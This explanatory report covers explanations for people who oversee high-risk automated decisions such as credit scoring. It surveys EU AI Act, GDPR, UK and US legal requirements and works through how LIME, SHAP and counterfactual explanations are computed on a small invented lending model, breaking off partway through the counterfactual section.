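# Explanations for people who oversee high-risk automated decisions

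## The overseer, the deployer and the explanation

An automated decision system takes data about a person or a situation and produces an output that an organisation acts on, such as a credit score, a ranking of job applicants or a flag on a medical scan. When a mistake could do serious harm, the organisation usually assigns someone to check the output, and often gives that person an explanation, which is an account of why the system produced it. Lawyers, computer scientists and psychologists have all written about this arrangement, but use different terms for its parts.

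### Who is involved

A high-risk system, in the ordinary sense, is an automated system whose errors can seriously harm a person's health, safety, rights or livelihood. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the term more narrowly. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but for systems that make or support decisions about people, classification starts from a list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the list's eight areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Only specific uses within each area count. For example, the list includes scoring a consumer's creditworthiness for a loan or mortgage, because the score can determine whether someone gets money, housing or electricity. It doesn't include scoring companies or, under the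 Commission's draft interpretation, systems meant only for premium credit cards or holiday loans.

Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people (automatically evaluates their personal traits) is never exempt. Adding a human reviewer does not make a system exempt. In the Commission's draft, a system needs human oversight because it is high-risk.

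The Act also distinguishes between the provider of a system and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds a scoring model and uses it to score its own customers is both provider and deployer.

The overseer is a person the deployer assigns to monitor the system's output and intervene when it is wrong or unsuitable. An overseer who checks single cases is a reviewer. The system gives the reviewer a recommendation, which may be a score, a label or a proposed decision. If the reviewer decides differently, that is an override. The affected person is the applicant, patient or claimant, who may not know that a system played any part in the decision.

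### What an overseer does

People have used "human oversight" for almost any arrangement that involves a human. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition that grew out of a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

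The last clause is the hardest to meet. If a deployer's reviewers sign every file but catch nothing, its oversight is ineffective by this definition. The word "deliberate" also matters because it excludes an employee who happens to notice something odd. A person has to be given the role and trained for it.

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can work, each harder than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means following the system's recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. Reviewers over-rely on the system when they follow wrong recommendations and under-rely on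 it when they reject right ones.

An explanation can supply only part of what oversight needs. To monitor a system, overseers need cues that something is wrong, and they have to notice the cues and read them correctly. In the framework, explanations are one source of cues, alongside system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts. Feedback on past outcomes helps overseers interpret what they see. To act on a cue, they also need authority, skill, willingness and a feasible way to step in.

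Two cases from the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) show how much lies outside that part (the EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed the notices on without a proper review. A better explanation might have helped the Polish advisers, who found the output hard to assess against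 individual cases, but it probably would not have changed the managers' behaviour or the Australian targets.

The overseer's position in the process also matters. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made without the person's contribution, the person is a "gate", which is how they interpret the common phrase "human in the loop". If the output takes effect by default but the person can stop or change it, the person is a "switch", or "human on the loop". The two can look nearly identical on a screen, where one program acts once the user approves and the other acts unless the user vetoes in time. But if the user is out sick for a week, applications pile up in the first program, while the second keeps issuing decisions that nobody has checked.

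Baum and Laux argue that a gate, where a person must approve every case, is not necessarily safer than a switch, where a person may intervene but does not have to. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgment is part of the process and does not oversee it, while a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better. Baum and Laux define oversight as a switch role that also requires genuine preparation and the capacity to intervene. In many offices one person will both run the process and oversee it. They allow for this, but note that someone who runs a process knows it well and has less critical distance from it.

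The EDPS similarly argues that a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to help officers choose between custody and rehabilitation. Officers had the final say and frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone does not establish automation bias, since officers should often follow a tool that is often right. Someone has to know which recommendations were wrong to distinguish trust that the tool has earned from rubber-stamping.

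### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is information meant to show why a system gave a particular recommendation or how it behaves in general. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives examples from credit scoring. "Your age, 55, contributed 40% towards the refusal" is a feature attribution, which assigns a number to an input's contribution. "Had you been 50 or younger, we would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the result. Because applicants cannot change their age, some methods look only for changes within the applicant's power, such as cancelling a credit card.

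Three related ideas are easy to confuse with explanation. The broadest is transparency, which covers explanations but also error rates, measures of uncertainty and the fact that a system is in use. For example, a lender could publish its model's accuracy every week without explaining any of its refusals.

Górski uses "interpretability" for a property of the model itself. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, turns age, income and debts into a score by a formula that a trained person can follow. A large neural network has no such readable formula, so developers apply a separate method afterwards to produce an explanation. Usage is unsettled, however, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) equates interpretability with explainability, defines it as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats explanation as one way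 to gain that understanding. Górski's distinction is more useful for a deployer, which chooses a model once but needs its reviewers to spend time on explanations in case after case.

A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but it need not describe how the decision was made. Suppose a model refuses an applicant largely because of her postcode. The lender might still truthfully justify the refusal by pointing out that her debts exceed the limit in its lending policy. Legal writers tend to join the two ideas. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, and a justification includes the explanation and adds why the outcome is right and just. Górski argues that consumers need the justification, and that technical explanations alone often amount to formal compliance without much substance. It is less clear which of the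 two a reviewer needs. A reviewer has to be able to justify the final decision, and she could do that from the file without knowing anything about the model. However, learning that the postcode drove the refusal might prompt her to read the file carefully.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole system. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a patient risk-assessment tool when she starts using it, and its reasoning about a particular patient when she treats them. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people in various roles needed both kinds. Their global explanations had to include biases, assumptions and limitations, and some benefited from a link to particular cases. In lending, a reviewer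 can learn a global explanation once, such as "the model is weak on self-employed applicants", but she has to read a local one, such as "two missed payments drove this refusal", for every file.

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. A developer can train an extra component on explanations that people wrote and have it produce a paragraph to go with each output. These paragraphs will read well, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that plausibility also does not depend on the model being right. A reviewer whose job is to catch wrong recommendations may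 therefore find a wrong one explained as persuasively as a right one.

A deployer cannot look up how faithful its explanations are, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Even a faithful explanation, such as a list of forty correctly computed attributions, may be of no use to a busy reviewer.

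Different readers need different things from an explanation. In Human-Centered Explainable AI, decision-makers aim to form appropriate trust in the system, while people affected by a decision want to contest it or find a way to change it. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that affected people may also expect to learn whether the system discriminates against certain groups; a deployer might want to know whether the system can inform its employees' decisions and cut costs. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), auditors and regulators may demand explanations that demonstrate compliance, often with rigorous documentation. Readers' needs also vary with their knowledge of AI and of the subject, according to *Information That Matters* (2024).

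A single counterfactual, such as "approved if monthly income were €200 higher", gives the applicant a target, and perhaps grounds for complaint if the lender recorded her income wrongly. The reviewer learns that the case was close to the approval threshold, but still does not know whether the recommendation is right. An auditor checking whether the lender treats women and men alike can do almost nothing with it, and would need the pattern across thousands of decisions.

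### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender uses a model that makes 1,000 approve-or-refuse recommendations a week on consumer loans, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong. A recommendation is right if it approves an applicant who would repay or refuses one who would not. Two reviewers have 3,000 minutes a week between them, or three minutes a case, and one of them must confirm or override each recommendation before the decision goes out. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewers are gates, but whether they also oversee anything depends on what happens in those three minutes.

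If they confirm everything, the lender makes 850 right decisions. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation yields a right decision and overriding a right one yields a wrong decision. Write *c* for the wrong recommendations that the reviewers correct and *d* for the right ones that they spoil:

right decisions = 850 + *c* − *d*

The reviewers therefore improve on the model only if more than half of their overrides are of wrong recommendations, when only 15% of all recommendations are wrong. Overriding 100 cases at random would correct about 15 and spoil about 85, leaving 780 right decisions. Reviewers who correct 60 and spoil 20 bring the total to 890. This count treats all errors alike, although they differ in the harm they do. A wrong refusal may leave a family without a home, and a wrong approval may leave someone with a debt they cannot repay. Still, the count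 provides a definite test of explanations, which is whether they raise *c* by more than they raise *d*.

The central question is whether explanations help the deployer meet its responsibility for the outcome under conditions like these. Someone who thinks accuracy is enough could propose improving the model instead. If the model were right 900 times in 1,000, the lender would gain as much as it would from reviewers who make a net 50 corrections every week.

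Two constraints make the reviewers' side of that comparison hard. The first is time. Reviewers have three minutes to read the application, the recommendation and the explanation and to make a decision, so time spent on the explanation leaves less for the rest. The EDPS holds that organisations should give reviewers sufficient time, but also observes that they typically deploy such systems to make decisions faster. The same wish for speed puts pressure on the time allowed for each review.

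The second is the capacity to learn. Reviewers could get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones if they had outcome feedback, meaning that they later found out what the right answer was. In lending, this feedback comes late or never. It takes months or years to see whether a borrower repays, and an applicant whom every lender refuses can never show that she would have repaid. Automation can also weaken the skill that reviewers start with. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation often leaves people with a more demanding task and less practice at it.

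## What the law requires of deployers and overseers

If a lender could gain as much from a better model as from its reviewers, it might prefer to drop the reviewers and the explanations. European law limits that choice, and American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a model made the decision. The provider of a system must give the deployer information, the deployer must give its overseers training and authority, and a refused applicant has her own claim against the organisation that refused her.

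### From the provider to the overseer

The AI Act's main duties on oversight will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that give the system's intended purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people. For example, a provider that knows its credit model does badly on self-employed applicants should say so in the instructions it gives the lender.

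The instructions must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore doesn't clearly require a provider to build in a feature attribution or a counterfactual for every case. A provider could argue that a score with well-documented error rates is transparent enough for a lender to use properly. It is hard to say whether regulators would accept this, partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements are late.

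Article 14 turns to the people assigned to oversight. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
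- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Explanations appear only as an example, under the third item. The provider must ensure that the overseer can interpret the output, and an explanation is one way to do that. A deployer may therefore not need explanations if its reviewers can interpret a score without them. A provider also doesn't meet the article's requirement by attaching an explanation that nobody can follow.

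The item on automation bias requires only awareness, and a reviewer who knows that people tend to over-rely on machines can still follow a wrong recommendation. Other parts of the article are stricter, since people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" and oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks. A regulator could use those words to ask whether reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that a checklist takes little effort but may pass oversight that does not work, while an empirical test takes substantial resources and depends on the context.

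Even a very accurate model doesn't exempt its provider from the oversight requirement in Article 14. Accuracy is a separate requirement, in Article 15, and oversight is meant in particular for the risks that remain once the provider has met the other requirements. But oversight measures have to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a better model might justify lighter oversight.

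The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, and not for other uses such as credit and hiring. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

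Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious enough risk, and tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or support decisions about them. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish employment offices would have had trouble meeting the training and authority requirements.

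Article 26 does not mention time. A lender that allows three minutes a case breaks no explicit rule, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file. Nor does the article require outcome feedback. Its rule on records may even get in the way, because deployers must keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, with a minimum of six months, and a borrower may take longer than that to default. A lender that deletes its logs at the minimum would lose the record it needs to show reviewers which of their overrides were right. (Financial institutions under EU governance rules keep the logs as part of the documentation those rules require.)

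### What changed in July 2026

Deployers of Annex III systems originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that entered into force about a week before that date, moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said that standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26, but they told the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, which might settle what "support" includes.

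The rule for older systems could matter more to some deployers than the delay. When a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the new date, the Act applies to the system's operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. If the invented lender's model is in service by November 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the lender could keep using it without ever having to give its reviewers what Article 26 describes.

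The amendments also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of it, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission's slides for national governments, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), describe a proposal with no binding obligation on providers and deployers, but the legislators kept this weaker one.

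Employers already have to do something about their reviewers' AI literacy, but the AI Act will not require them until December 2027 to make sure that reviewers are competent to review their cases.

### The right to explanation in Article 86

Articles 13, 14 and 26 mostly concern relations within or between organisations, whereas Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by a decision. She can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect her similarly significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

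The first of these is unusual because a lender can't meet it just by listing the applicant's debts and missed payments. The lender also has to describe what the model contributed and, presumably, what the reviewer did with the model's output. That would be awkward to explain if its reviewers confirm every output.

It is not entirely clear how much the model must have contributed to the decision. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, while recital 171, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. A recital guides interpretation but cannot replace the article. The difference would matter to an applicant whose score was one of several factors a reviewer weighed. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge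 the decision effectively. The article does not contain that test, though an explanation that was useless for a challenge would hardly be "meaningful", as the article requires.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but people may not be able to use it yet. The July amendments postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general date still governs it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. According to the European Commission's slides, no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect even if it applies.

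The slides are not binding and concerned the proposal, but the final law has the same structure on this point. Probably, the right has been in force since August 2026 but nobody can rely on it before December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 can already be used because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists. This argument seems weak, because the article also requires the system to be high-risk, and only Article 6 makes a listed system high-risk.

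Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the General Data Protection Regulation often does for fully automated decisions.

### Credit scores under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In a credit decision, the lender is normally a controller. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, except when it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

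Article 15(1)(h) also gives a person the right to ask the controller whether it makes such decisions about her and, if so, to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

Both rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a controller has a reason to put a person at the end of the process. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities warned that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

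The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated OQ's credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions.

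The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes one of the facts before the Court, that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court was also worried that if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score came about, but not from the agency, which did.

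SCHUFA concerned two organisations, and it is uncertain how far its reasoning extends to a single lender with its own model and reviewers. If it does extend, it creates a difficulty for good models as well as bad ones, because the Court's test concerns how much the score influences the result. When a model is right 99% of the time, even careful reviewers will rarely depart from its score, so the lender would need other evidence that their review is genuine, such as records of what they checked.

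In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the affected person must receive. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. An Austrian court had already decided that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court had to enforce that ruling and asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

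The Court answered that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must meet it even when the processing is complex. The right is meant to let CK express her view and contest the decision under Article 22, and an equation with two hundred coefficients would not help her do either.

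The Court then suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. As a hypothetical example, the company might write that CK would have passed if she had lived at her current address for two years rather than five months.

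A counterfactual explanation is not guaranteed to be enough, because the Court left the assessment to the national judge and a single counterfactual covers only the data that it changes. CK could learn that her address history mattered and still not know that the company had also used her age. The words "actually applied" also make it a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful to the model. A clear and plausible letter that misdescribes the model would therefore seem to fail, and a deployer has no direct way to check whether the description is accurate.

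Companies can no longer refuse to disclose information simply by invoking trade secrets. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a controller that believes the information is a trade secret must disclose it to the competent court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for a lender to do without reviewers. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 are separate and did not change the GDPR. The current Article 22 applies unless Parliament and the Council adopt a new one.

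### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

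Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. A UK lender may fully automate significant decisions about people without fitting into one of three exceptions, provided that it has a lawful basis for using the data and puts safeguards in place. Article 22B keeps strict limits for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the lender must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22C does not mention the model's logic, so on its own it requires less than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

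A UK deployer's duties therefore depend on the test. Suppose the invented lender operates in the UK and believes that its two reviewers take it outside Article 22C, so it tells refused applicants nothing about automated decisions and offers them no further review. If the reviewers have been confirming everything, the lender has been making fully automated decisions without any of the safeguards, and is worse off than if it had admitted that the process was automated.

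The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, is largely responsible for interpreting what makes involvement meaningful. Under its established guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers must actively check a recommendation, must not apply it routinely, and need the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take additional factors into account. The ICO issued draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026, and deployers should treat its details as provisional unless the ICO has confirmed them in a final version.

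Meeting these criteria takes time, which the statute does not mention. A reviewer with three minutes can perhaps weigh a score, but she probably cannot also consider all the input data and look for factors that the model lacks. An explanation might help by pointing her to the inputs that mattered most. But if she reads only those inputs, the system determines what she considers, and her review does not meet the ICO's criteria.

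### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. This duty long predates machine learning and does not depend on automation, so the lender owes an explanation whether or not a person reviews the decision.

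The official commentary on Regulation B is more precise about content than anything in the European texts. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because she may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. More than four reasons are unlikely to help her, according to the commentary. But the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable without any indication that the residence was too short. An American notice can therefore be faithful and fully compliant while giving the applicant less to act on than the counterfactual that the CJEU suggested.

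The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human review. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons given must come from the factors in the scoring system. If the application passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score fell in a grey band that neither approves nor refuses the application, and an employee refused it after an assessment, the reasons must come from both the scoring factors and the employee's review. A lender can comply only if it knows whether the score, the review or both led to each refusal.

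Colorado tried to extend duties of this kind beyond credit. Its 2024 AI Act covered "consequential decisions" in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and health care. After an adverse decision, a deployer would have to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The affected person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators set the law to start in February 2026, then in August 2025 postponed it to 30 June 2026 so that they could revise it first. The 2024 text is a useful example of how far a state was prepared to go, but a deployer in Colorado should check what has replaced or amended it before relying on it.

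### The applicant's explanation and the reviewer's

Most of the legal detail about explanations concerns the people affected by a decision. Article 86, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and Regulation B all describe, with varying precision, what those people must receive. For overseers, the law mostly describes the abilities they should have and leaves open what information would give them those abilities. A deployer short of money might reasonably ask whether it can give the same text to overseers and affected people.

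Sometimes the explanation given to the reviewer can't be reused for the applicant. Suppose a lender's model recommends approving a loan, citing a high income and a long employment record, but the reviewer finds that the payslips are forged and refuses. A refusal letter based on the model's explanation would give reasons for approving the loan, and only the reviewer knows the true reason for the refusal. Every override has this problem to some degree, because the applicant needs an explanation of the lender's decision, and the reviewer's text explains only the recommendation that was overridden.

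When the reviewer agrees with the model, one text could explain the decision to both the reviewer and the applicant, but it would probably serve one of them badly. A self-employed applicant refused for low income may need only the income figure and a counterfactual to contest the result. The reviewer has to find out before the decision whether refusal would be a mistake, and would get more from learning that the figure came from a single month's bank statement and that the model often wrongly refuses self-employed people. A letter that gives the principal reasons for refusal also leaves out any factors supporting approval, which a reviewer needs to see to catch a mistake.

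The reviewer and the applicant both have an interest in the input data, since either may notice a wrong figure. The lender could reasonably start both texts with the same list of inputs, then tailor the rest to each reader. The reviewer can see trade secrets and error rates that the lender may not want to send to every applicant, and she needs them within three minutes. The applicant has weeks to study her letter, but she may never have heard of the model and has to decide whether to contest its result.

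## How explanations are computed from a model

Most programs that produce explanations treat the model as a black box. They feed it altered versions of the case, record how the output changes and summarize the results for the reviewer. A developer decides which versions to try and how to summarize the results, and those decisions can change the explanation even if the model and the case stay the same.

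A deliberately tiny version of the invented lender's model makes this easy to check. Suppose it estimates the risk of default from only two factors, high debt and a missed payment, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is 0.50 or more:

| Applicant's file | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.20 |
| High debt only | 0.35 |
| Missed payment only | 0.40 |
| Both factors | 0.70 |

One applicant has both, so the model recommends refusal. The table is the entire model, so anyone can check an explanation against it. A real model may have dozens of inputs, and nobody could list all its answers.

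High debt alone adds 0.15 to the risk, and a missed payment alone adds 0.20. Together they add 0.50, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call this extra 0.15 an interaction, and several of the methods below differ mainly in how they handle it.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Its premise is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. The program makes many copies of the case with some features removed, asks the model for its output on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model *g* to the outputs of the complicated model *f* by minimising

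Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the copies *z*, π(*z*) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps *g* short enough to read. Usually *g* is a weighted sum of a few features, and the reviewer sees the weights as bars for and against the recommendation.

The applicant's case has only four possible versions, so the program can try them all. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1 and the weight halves with each factor removed. The best fit is then

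risk ≈ 0.133 + 0.25 (if debt is high) + 0.30 (if a payment was missed)

The reviewer would see a bar of 0.30 for the missed payment and one of 0.25 for debt. The fitted sum gives the applicant's risk as 0.683 rather than 0.70 because it has no term for the interaction. The bars also depend on the weights. If all four versions count equally, the bars shrink to 0.275 and 0.225. If the weights fall off very steeply, the bars approach 0.35 and 0.30, the exact effects of removing each factor alone from this applicant's file. The developer chooses how steeply the weights fall, and the screen does not have to show the reviewer that choice.

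Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly irregular even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. LIME can measure how well the weighted sum fits and show the result to the user. The features used in an explanation can also be unsuited to describing the model's behavior. In their example, an image model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and LIME cannot explain this by the presence or absence of patches because the tone covers the whole image.

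LIME can still reveal that a model with high accuracy is untrustworthy. In the same paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

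### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a group among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is in the group. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The inputs are the members and the model's output is what they divide. For *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

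φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a baseline, which is another applicant or group of applicants. The first bracket makes the expression an average over every possible order of adding the factors.

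With two factors there are two orders. Take "neither factor" as the baseline, with a risk of 0.20. If debt comes first, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.35, and the missed payment raises it from 0.35 to 0.70. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 0.20 and debt adds 0.30. So:

- debt: (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225
- missed payment: (0.35 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.275

The two values add up to 0.50, the gap between the baseline and the applicant. Each factor gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction. The reviewer typically sees a chart that rises from 0.20 to 0.70 in two steps. The chart doesn't show that 0.15 of the rise needed both factors together.

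A uniqueness theorem supports dividing the output this way. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each factor a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up to the model's output, an absent factor gets zero, and a factor's number does not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first or the third, as the 0.683 above illustrates. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP method uses the same kind of fitting as LIME, but with weights that force an exact match at the baseline and at the applicant.

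The theorem doesn't choose the baseline, however, and the baseline matters a great deal:

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| High debt only | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Missed payment only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half neither, half high debt only | 0.275 | 0.1125 | 0.3125 |

Each of these rows correctly explains why this applicant is riskier than a particular comparison group. If everyone in that group is also in debt, debt cannot explain the difference, so it gets a zero. But a reviewer who sees that zero will probably conclude that debt didn't matter, even though clearing it would cut the risk to 0.40 and reverse the refusal.

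Even with a sensible baseline, subtracting a feature's contribution from the model's output may not give the output without that feature. Without the debt, the model would give the applicant a risk of 0.40, not the 0.475 obtained by subtracting debt's 0.225 from 0.70. If the lender refused applicants with a risk of 0.45 or higher, a reviewer who relied on the subtraction would wrongly tell her that paying off her debt would not change the decision.

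The formula also requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. For each input, the program must consider 2^(*n* − 1) sets, which is two in this example and more than half a million with 20 inputs. Software for general use therefore estimates the values from samples. It also commonly assumes that the inputs vary independently, so it may run the model on very unlikely combinations, such as a tiny income and an enormous mortgage.

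### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change that would alter the recommendation. If *x* is the applicant's file, *f* the model and *d* a measure of how much two files differ, the program has to

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) over all *x′* in *A*, subject to *f*(*x′*) < 0.50

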